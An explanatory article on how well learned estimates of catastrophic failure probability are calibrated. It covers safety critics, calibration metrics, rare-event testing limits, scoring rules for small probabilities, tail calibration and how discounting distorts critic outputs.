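# How well calibrated are learned estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure?

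## What does it mean for a failure estimate to be calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. For example, a weather service is calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30% of the days for which it gave a 30% chance of rain. Meteorologists have checked forecasts this way for decades, and machine learning researchers now do the same because many learned systems produce probabilities that people or other programs act on. Some of these are probabilities of failure, such as a robot falling, a car hitting something, or a software repair breaking the software. Such an estimate may determine whether the system goes ahead at all, so it matters whether failures occur about 1% of the time when the estimate is 1%.

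A household robot carrying a glass of water from the sink to the table might drop it. We can describe this case with four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial from rewards and penalties. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, such as its grip, its speed and what lies on the floor. An *action* is one command to its motors. The *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A *value function* estimates the total reward or penalty to expect from a state onwards if the robot follows a given policy. Some value functions also take a proposed action as input, so they can evaluate the action before the robot carries it out.

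Engineers could use three methods to estimate the chance that this robot will drop a glass. One is to train a safety critic, a value function that learns from failures instead of rewards. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) did this for a four-legged robot that could fall and a five-fingered hand that could drop an object. Their critic takes a state and a proposed action and estimates the probability of future failure. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the robot is not allowed to take the action.

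Another way is to learn the whole range of outcomes and look at the worst ones. An ordinary value function estimates only the average, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one route to the table always earns the robot 90 points, while a shortcut earns 100 points on 99 trips out of 100 and loses 900 on the other. Both routes average 90. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued for learning the distribution of the return (the total reward of a run) and not only its mean. A distributional critic could show the shortcut's 1% chance of losing 900 points.

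Or, if a language model plans the robot's errands, someone can ask it how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who asks this of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a programming task on its own. The task is to repair an authentication service. The stated chance of success is 72% before work begins, 78% partway through and 92% for the finished patch. Another agent, told to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

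In terms of failure, those forecasts were 28%, 22%, 8% and 15%. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single failure can't show that the 8% was miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 8% on a hundred occasions should see about eight failures, and this may have been one of them.

### What the probability refers to

"The chance that the robot fails" has no value until somebody fixes the policy, the starting situation, the event that counts as failure and the length of time. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, build all of these into their definition of safety. Turned round to give the chance of failure from one safe starting state $s$, it comes to

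$$F_\pi(s, H) = \Pr(\text{at least one of } s_1, \dots, s_H \text{ is unsafe})$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_H$ are the states that the system passes through in its next $H$ steps under policy $\pi$. If the system may start from any of several states, their definition goes by the worst of them.

The policy matters because the danger of an action depends on what the system does afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered this problem in training. If the critic's data include the random actions of an early policy, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless ones followed it. The critic would then overestimate the probability of failure for the careful policy that engineers eventually use.

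The time horizon can change the probability of failure more than anything else. A robot that drops a glass on 0.1% of its trips has a 63% chance of dropping at least one in a thousand trips, if the trips are independent. Laurenti and Lahijanian give a simpler example, in which a point moves at each step by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, and counts as safe between −1 and 1. If it starts within 0.25 of the centre, a standard proof technique guarantees at least an 82.75% chance that it stays safe for ten steps. With no time limit, its chance of staying safe is zero, because the noise eventually pushes it out.

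A language model's starting situation includes the text available to it. Kaddour and colleagues define their quantity as the probability that an agent succeeds at a task *given the information available*, which may be only the task description or may include a finished patch. Two calibrated forecasters with different information can therefore give forecasts of 28% and 8% for the same repair.

Calibrated forecasts for each step also don't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with an example. An agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and the run succeeds only if both do. A forecast of one half is calibrated at each step, and multiplying the two gives a one-in-four chance of success. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, so that both succeed on heads and fail on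 tails, the run succeeds half the time. If heads makes the first step succeed and the second fail, and tails does the reverse, the run never succeeds.

### How a critic gets its number

The plainest way to estimate a failure probability is to run the system many times and count. If the robot sets off from the sink 1,000 times and drops the glass 12 times, the Monte Carlo estimate is 1.2%. A critic can learn from the same counts, one run at a time. Write $V(s)$ for its current estimate in state $s$, and let $G$ be 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 if it did not. After each run the estimate moves a little towards the outcome:

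$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[G - V(s)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the final outcome with the immediate reward or cost $r$ plus the estimate for the next state, $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. In a safety critic, a value below 1 reduces the weight of failures further in the future.

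Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference (TD) learning with a drive home. A driver leaving the highway expects to be home in 15 minutes but gets stuck behind a truck and takes 23. Monte Carlo learning waits until the driver is home and then, with a step size of one half, raises the 15-minute estimate by four minutes. TD learning can update the estimate during the drive. Ten minutes after the exit, the driver is behind the truck and expects ten more minutes, for a total of 20, so it raises the estimate by two and a half minutes.

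For failures the same idea gives a neat equation. Let $I(s)$ be 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the discount, the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues aims at

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy takes next. The chance of failing is 1 if failure has already happened; otherwise it is the average chance of failing from wherever the system goes next. The exact failure probability satisfies this equation. A trained network only approximates it, and TD learning corrects each estimate by reference to another estimate, which may itself be wrong. To find out whether the critic's 1% means 1%, someone still has to run the robot and count the drops.

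### Measuring the match

Let $p$ be the forecast probability of failure in one case, and let $y$ be 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it did not. The forecasts are calibrated if

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = x) = x$$

for every value $x$ that the forecaster uses. A reliability diagram puts this on paper, with forecasts along the horizontal axis and observed frequencies up the vertical one. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points below it mark forecasts that overestimate failure, and points above it mark underestimates.

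Most systems rarely give exactly the same number twice, so analysts usually sort forecasts into bins and plot one point per bin. The resulting diagram can depend heavily on the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one season of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins under the constraint that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

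The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the binned diagram into one number and inherits its dependence on the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m \rvert$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ cases. Its average forecast is $\bar{p}_m$, and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of its cases that failed. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

A forecaster can score zero and be of little help. Anyone who knows the base rate, the overall frequency of failure, can repeat it for every case and be calibrated. What is missing is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that fail than to those that do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the share of false alarms as the alarm threshold moves. It has a simpler reading as a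 probability. Draw one failure and one success at random, with forecasts $p_1$ and $p_0$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_1 > p_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_1 = p_0)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the forecasts leaves the AUROC unchanged. For example, halving every forecast changes the calibration but not the AUROC.

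Proper scoring rules take account of both qualities. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they give what they believe to be the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty works out as

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

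which is smallest at $p = q$. Compare the plain absolute error, $\lvert p - y \rvert$. Its expected value is $q + p(1 - 2q)$, so whenever failure is less likely than not, the best strategy is to forecast zero. A critic trained on that penalty would learn to report no danger anywhere. The meteorologist Glenn Brier made the point when proposing the score: nobody could "game" it, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts.

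The logarithmic score, which is $-\log p$ when the failure happens and $-\log(1-p)$ when it does not, is also proper, but it penalizes false reassurance much more heavily. A single failure that was given a probability of exactly zero makes the penalty infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, considered this an unacceptable value judgement. Such a heavy penalty is easier to defend when the failure is a catastrophe.

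### One hundred failures, three predictors

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips and drops the glass on 100 of them, all during the 1,000 trips when the floor was wet. Predictor A gives every trip a 1% chance of failure. Predictor B gives wet trips a 10% chance and dry trips 0%. Predictor C gives wet trips a 50% chance and dry trips 5%.

| Predictor | Wet floor | Dry floor | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
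|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0099 |
| B | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.0090 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 0.085 | 0.955 | 0.0273 |

A is calibrated because 1% of the trips it rates at 1% end in a drop, but it has no discrimination. B is also calibrated, since 100 of the 1,000 wet trips end in a drop and none of the dry ones do. Its AUROC is below 1 because 900 of the 9,900 successful trips are also wet and get the same forecast as the failures. C ranks the trips in the same order as B, so it has the same AUROC. But its forecasts are 40 percentage points too high on a tenth of the trips and 5 points too high on the rest, which gives an ECE of 0.085. They add up to 950 expected drops, compared with the 100 that occur.

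The Brier score ranks B first and C last, below a predictor that cannot tell one trip from another. To find out why, split the score into parts, as Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, does:

$$\text{mean score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Here it is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ for every forecaster, and A's score is exactly this. Discrimination lowers B's and C's scores by 0.0009 each, and miscalibration raises C's by 0.0183. B's advantage over A looks small because failures are rare, which also makes all of these measures harder to estimate.

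Real systems' estimates can become less informative, like A's, while their calibration figures improve. Resin re-examined a published method for adjusting the probabilities of image classifiers, averaging the results over seven classifiers. On a test with 100 kinds of object, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than nine-tenths. It would have looked successful if only the calibration error had been reported, but the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

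### When the order is enough

Suppose the robot's owner can watch 1,000 of the 10,000 trips. With either B or C, the owner would choose the wet trips, which is when all the drops happen. A doesn't help distinguish between trips, so the owner would have to choose at random and would see about ten drops. C is therefore as good as B for choosing which trips to watch, even though its estimates are far off.

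They do harm once somebody sets a threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the rule for a rational decision maker: the threshold $\theta$ at which to raise the alarm satisfies

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed failure}}$$

If a broken glass is as bad as 24 needless cancellations, the owner should cancel any trip with a failure probability above 4%. Under A, the robot makes every trip, and the 100 drops are as bad as 2,400 needless cancellations. Under B, it cancels the wet trips, for a total loss of 900 needless cancellations. C's estimates all exceed 4%, so the robot cancels every trip, for a total loss of 9,900. C ranks the trips as well as B does, but using it with the 4% threshold leads to eleven times the loss. The owner could fix this by raising the threshold to, say, 20%, but would have to count actual drops to learn that 20%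 was sensible.

In practice, it is easy to confuse using estimates to rank patches with using them as probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues describe a scheme in which human reviewers see the patches with low estimates of success and the rest go through automatically. If reviewers take the twenty patches with the lowest estimates each day, the estimates only need to put the patches in the right order. But a rule that accepts every patch with an estimated failure probability under 5% is reliable only if patches estimated at 5% fail about 5% of the time.

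Comparing the robot with an alternative also requires calibrated estimates. Suppose a person drops 2% of glasses, twice the robot's rate. A buyer who averages the forecasts from A or B will get 1% and choose the robot, but a buyer who uses C will get 9.5% and hire the person.

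## How can calibration be tested when failures are rare?

The robot dropped 100 glasses in 10,000 trips, which was enough to show that predictor C's estimates were far too high. Rarer failures provide much less evidence. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 runs, and a predictor always puts its failure probability at zero. The predictor misses every failure, but this barely affects the usual measures. Its error adds $(p-q)^2 = 0.000001$ to the expected Brier score, which would be 0.000999 even for a perfect forecaster. The ECE is 0.001, which looks excellent.

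The logarithmic score has the opposite problem. It gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty after the first failure, even if the true rate is one in a billion. Until then, a forecast of zero gets a perfect result on both scores. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and a predictor that says zero would then beat one that correctly says 0.1%.

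### How many trials it takes

If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report that a complication has never happened to them. A surgeon with 300 operations and no complications can rule out only rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

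A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so a tester has to see failures to measure it. When failures are rare and independent, a count of $k$ failures has a standard error of about $\sqrt{k}$, which is a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A relative standard error of 20% therefore requires about 25 failures, or about 25 million trials if the failure rate is one in a million.

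Measuring a failure rate can take more episodes than training the system did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, spent 300,000 episodes training a simulated humanoid to stand, after which it fell in about one episode in 110,000. Measuring that rate with a relative standard error of 20% would take 2.75 million episodes, about nine times as many as the training. Even very large samples can be too small to measure the rarest events precisely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated reference probabilities by running small language models on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion. An output with a probability of one in a billion would be expected to occur about four times in that sample, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

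Testing calibration takes more data than estimating a single failure rate, because each level of forecast needs its own failures. Suppose a critic puts the chance that a robot drops its load at 1 in 10,000 for some trips, 1 in 100,000 for others and 1 in a million for the rest. Checking each level to within 20% takes about 25 drops, which means about 250,000, 2.5 million and 25 million trips. If only a tenth of all trips get the lowest rating, the robot has to make 250 million trips in total. Comparing the sum of all the forecasts with the total number of drops takes only about 25 drops overall, but a critic that is too high on some trips and too low on others can pass that check.

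### What a clean test is worth

When failures are rare, a small test will usually record none, whatever the system is like. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports experiments in which tools failed at random at set rates while a language model used them. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, there were 90 test cells of 50 trials each, and none contained a tool failure. Even at the highest of those rates, a cell of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures, so the empty cells gave no information about the model. The paper calls this the empty-tail artifact and recommends counting the failures that occurred at the lowest rates before interpreting a curve.

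*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves the same point as a theorem for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. For any trial budget and safety threshold, there is a harm rate below which no harm-free result within the budget is informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A tester can get above this rate by using a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers, which are more common. But the test then measures the rate of a different event, and the tester needs a separate argument that borderline answers predict serious ones.

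After a test with no failures, zero is too low an estimate, and the upper limit is deliberately too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious number in a further calculation can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a new robot has made 100 trips without a drop, and a person drops 2% of glasses. The robot's upper limit is 3%, so a buyer who relies on that limit hires the person. A Bayesian would start with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about the drop rate before the test. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives a mean drop rate of $1/102$ after the test, just under 1%, which favours the robot.

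However, different priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about half that figure. The paper's advice is to be "candid" instead of conservative, by putting what is really known into the prior and using the whole resulting distribution. With few or no failures, much of the answer then comes from the prior, and the test can do little to check that prior.

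### The limit in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Civil aviation often requires fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

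Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out how long it would take to test for such a rate. They used the term ultrareliable for systems with failure rates below $10^{-7}$ per hour. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is then:

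| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that budgets would rarely stretch to more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit from a Bayesian direction. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer brings no prior knowledge of its failure rate. If that rate is constant, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

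$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

At $t = t_0$ this probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of surviving another thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. In one example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million must more or less believe before testing that the program has those odds.

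Another possible source of that belief is the record of the people who built the program. If a development method has produced $n$ satisfactory products out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one is satisfactory is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For ten products that is 92%, far below the confidence that a $10^{-9}$ requirement calls for. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proofs, but these apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but in their view not dramatically.

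Extrapolating from more common failures can underestimate the rate of rare ones. Engineers sometimes run three separately written versions of a program and let them vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the versions fail independently, joint failures should occur at a rate of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. Butler and Finelli considered the case where the versions share some weaknesses and the true rate is $10^{-5}$ per hour. The estimate would then be more than 300 times too low, and a year of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

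Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can compare reliability models only at low or moderate reliability, where failures are common enough to count. A model's good or bad performance there may not carry over to ultra-low failure rates. The same limit applies to any learned estimate of failure, so good calibration at 1 in 100 doesn't establish that a critic's estimates of one in a million are accurate.

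Readers later thought these papers set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, often a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their paper. What a tester can claim depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence the claim needs. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but these leave doubt about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks each output judges it correctly.

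The two also objected to others using their argument to excuse certification without any numerical evidence, on the grounds that the numbers could not be obtained. They thought a calculation showing little ground for confidence before deployment was useful.

### Scores for small probabilities

Sometimes researchers know the true probabilities, at least roughly, because they have run billions of simulations. They can then compare an estimate $p$ directly with the true probability $q$. For rare events, the ratio of the two matters more than the difference. An estimate of one in a million for a true rate of one in 100,000 is off by only 0.000009 but is ten times too low.

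The simplest score of this kind is squared error in log space, $(\log_{10} p - \log_{10} q)^2$. An estimate that is ten times too high or ten times too low gets a score of 1, however rare the event is. The score is undefined for an estimate of zero, and it is not a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, the probability of failure is the average, about 1 in 20,000. But the forecaster minimizes the expected score by averaging the logarithms and reporting 1 in a million, which is fifty times too low.

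The Itakura–Saito loss is proper:

$$D(q, p) = \frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

A tenfold overestimate gives a loss of $0.1 + \ln 10 - 1 = 1.40$, and a tenfold underestimate gives a loss of $10 - \ln 10 - 1 = 6.70$, almost five times as much. But an estimate of zero still gives an infinite loss, and some methods for estimating rare events often return zero. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, whose benchmark Parulekar and Liu used, had dealt with this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates before scoring them. Fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

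Parulekar and Liu proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss in July 2026 to keep the good properties and make zeros finite. It adds up the cost of the error over all the probabilities $t$ between the truth and the estimate:

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t - q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The integral can be read as a weighted sum over many users, each of whom raises an alarm at a different threshold $t$. An error affects only the users whose thresholds lie between $q$ and $p$, because only they make the wrong decision. Each one's expected loss is proportional to the distance between $t$ and $q$. The weight function $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$ determines how much each user counts. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to users with very low thresholds, for whom a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm.

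To compare errors on events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by $q^{\alpha-2}$. With $\varepsilon$ set to zero, the cost of a tenfold error is then the same at every $q$. Their formulas give the following costs:

| Loss | $\alpha$ | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0 | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| Logarithmic score (approximately, for small probabilities) | 1 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
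| SPB, symmetric | 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Itakura–Saito | 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| SPB, very averse to underestimates | 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

The Brier score, which is a squared error, penalizes a tenfold overestimate a hundred times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. The logarithmic score also penalizes the overestimate more, even though it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero when the failure occurs. A developer who trains or selects a safety critic with either score therefore penalizes false reassurance less than a false alarm of the same factor.

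The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss for an estimate of zero finite, but the analyst has to choose the value of $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, one of the values Parulekar and Liu used, that loss is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the comparison between their two leading methods hardly changed. But the losses of the methods that often returned zero fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ grew, so those methods' scores partly reflect the analyst's choice.

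The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking of two estimators. If one is always ten times too high, and the other is exactly right half the time and ten times too low the other half, their average losses at $\alpha = 1.5$ are 2.96 and 1.48, so the second ranks better. At $\alpha = 2$ the losses are 1.40 and 3.35, so the first does. Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal with real estimators on a one-layer language model. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the average loss was 17 for their own method and 67 for a rival that tends to overestimate. At $\alpha = 2$ the losses were 670 and 8.

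The true probability has the lowest loss at all of these settings, so $\alpha$ matters only when choosing between estimates that are wrong. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons and between 3 and 6 for an audit of catastrophic risk. But a setting of 3 penalizes exaggeration only lightly, since an estimator that makes every risk ten times too high would have a loss of only 0.405.

### Calibration in the tail

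A distributional critic forecasts a whole distribution rather than a single probability of failure. For example, it might forecast how much money a trading program will lose in a day, and the user may care mainly about the largest losses. Let $F(y)$ be the forecast probability that the loss is at most $y$, and let $Y$ be the loss that occurs. The usual check is to compute $F(Y)$ for each case. If the forecasts are calibrated in this sense, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one loss in ten exceeds the forecast's 90th percentile.

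Forecasts can pass this check and still be badly wrong about extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Suppose the loss is always equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On half of the days, chosen at random, the forecaster predicts an even spread from −1 to 1, and on the other days an even spread from 0 to 2. The losses always land in the upper half of the first forecast and the lower half of the second. Across all days, their positions within the forecast ranges are evenly spread, so the forecaster passes. But the forecasts give a loss above 0.99 an average probability of 25.5%, when it happens on only 1% of days.

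Their definition of tail calibration has two conditions, which must hold in the limit as a threshold $t$ rises towards the largest possible loss. The first is about how often extreme losses occur:

$$\frac{\Pr(Y > t)}{\mathbb{E}[1 - F(t)]} \to 1$$

The numerator is the true frequency of losses above $t$, and the denominator is the average forecast probability of such a loss. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts underestimate extreme losses. In the example, the ratio is 0.01/0.255, or about 0.04, and it keeps falling as $t$ approaches 1.

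The second condition is about how bad the extreme losses are once they occur. Among the cases where $Y$ exceeds $t$, the quantity

$$Z = \frac{F(Y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster can meet the first condition and fail this one. Suppose some days are much more dangerous than others, and the forecaster knows how common dangerous days are but labels the days at random. The average forecast probability of an extreme loss is then correct at every threshold. But extreme losses mostly come on the dangerous days, when the forecast is usually for a milder one, so the forecasts underestimate how far the losses go beyond the threshold.

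These checks are needed whichever score is used. Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from forecasts with the wrong tail, and they extend the result to classes of scores used together. An error confined to very rare outcomes hardly changes an average score, as the forecast of zero for a 1-in-1,000 failure shows.

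Tail calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination either. A forecaster who gives the same long-run distribution of losses every day can meet both conditions without distinguishing dangerous days from safe ones, as predictor A did with the robot's trips. To detect this, Allen and colleagues group the cases by what was known beforehand and repeat the checks within each group.

The definition describes a limit, but a tester has a finite set of cases and must pick a threshold that is high enough to test the extremes and low enough to leave enough cases above it. With a threshold that one loss in 10,000 exceeds, estimating the first ratio to within 20% takes about 250,000 cases, and each additional group takes about that many again.

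## Do safety critics output true failure probabilities?

Safety critics usually don't output true failure probabilities. In theory they could, because the equation that defines a safety critic has the exact failure probability as its solution. But many implementations discount distant failures, which changes the solution, and training adds errors that tend to make a robot's chosen actions look safer than they are. Some researchers deliberately raise the estimates to prevent accidents, which makes the output more a warning score than a probability.

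### How a total cost becomes a probability

To make a value function estimate the probability of failure, engineers give a run a score of 1 if it enters a failed state, where the run ends, and 0 if it never does. The average score over many runs is then the share that fail. Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) built their critic on this idea. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used it too, with simulated robots that had to push blocks without toppling them or walk without falling.

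Let $T$ be the number of steps until the robot fails, counted from a safe state $s$ in which it takes action $a$. If it never fails, $T$ is infinite. The critic's target is

$$Q(s,a) = \Pr(T < \infty)$$

As explained earlier, the chance of failing before a step is the average of the chances after it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

where $Q$ is 1 in any failed state. This is a Bellman equation, the general name for an equation that ties the value of one state to the value of the next.

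Srinivasan and colleagues multiply the next estimate by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that $Q(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$. A failure $T$ steps away goes through this multiplication $T$ times, and the target becomes

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$$

where a run that never fails counts as zero. The discount limits how far back the critic spreads the blame for a failure. It also ensures that the equation has only one solution. Without it, a critic that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies the equation, even for a robot that never fails.

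### What the discount does to the number

Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of failing at every step, whatever state it is in. With a discount of 0.99, the correct output is

$$Q = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.99^k \times 0.999^{k-1} \times 0.001 \approx 0.09$$

A perfectly trained critic therefore outputs 9%. The chance that the robot fails within 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, and with no time limit it is certain to fail. More training can't close the gap, because 9% is the right answer to the discounted equation. Other discounts give very different answers for the same robot:

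| Discount | Output of a perfect critic |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

An engineer with a threshold of 10% would let the robot run under the first two settings and stop it under the other two, although its actual risk is the same under all four.

The discounted output of 9% is the probability that the robot fails before an imaginary timer ends the run. The timer has a 1% chance of going off at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. For this robot, the 9% equals the chance of failing within about 94 steps. An engineer who needs the probability of failure during a thousand-step delivery would have to convert the number.

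No simple conversion works when the danger varies over time. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of causing a failure at the next step and is harmless after that, while another leads to certain failure in 300 steps. The correct discounted outputs are 9.9% and 4.9%, which rank certain failure as the safer choice, and a threshold of 5% would allow it. The estimate does rise as the failure gets closer, so the robot may still turn back if a safe action remains. But the discount harms the critic's discrimination as well as its calibration, and rescaling the outputs can't put them in the right order.

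Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the discount and the threshold for each task in a practice environment where failures did no harm. This is a sensible way to get good behaviour, but it means the threshold can't be read literally as a probability of failure. In one of their simulations, an agent has to get past two lava pits to reach a goal while random noise disturbs its movements. With a threshold of 0.05 it goes around the pits, and with 0.2 it goes straight between them. The threshold therefore controls how much risk the agent accepts, but the experiment doesn't test whether a path rated at 0.2 ends in the lava one time in five.

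Using the critic still reduced falls. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time with it while learning to run faster, and about three times as often without it. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted failure probability stays below the threshold if the critic is exact and some other conditions hold, but they don't assume those conditions in their experiments. Even with that guarantee, the robot with the constant risk would satisfy a 10% threshold and still fail on 63% of thousand-step runs.

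### Getting the real probability back

A critic can do without the discount if it keeps track of the time left. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the probability of failing within the next $h$ steps. Then

$$Q_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Q_{h-1}(s',a')]$$

with $Q_0 = 0$ in every safe state. For the robot with the constant risk, this gives 0.1% for one step, just under 0.2% for two, and 63% for 1,000. The recursion is exact, but the critic has to learn a separate answer for every horizon. Dropping the time limit altogether is often useless, because noise may make eventual failure certain from every state, safe or dangerous.

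Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, start from the same recursion, written for survival instead of failure, and work out what happens over long horizons. Under mild conditions, the probability of surviving $t$ steps from state $s$ settles into the form

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } t \text{ steps from } s) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\lambda^t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the survival probability that remains after each further step, and it is the same for every starting state. The function $\varphi(s)$ measures how safe each state is compared with the others, and the constant $c$ sets the scale. $\lambda$ is the recursion's largest eigenvalue and $\varphi$ is the matching eigenfunction, which explains the method's name. For the robot with constant risk, $\lambda$ is 0.999 and both $c$ and $\varphi$ can be 1, so the formula correctly gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

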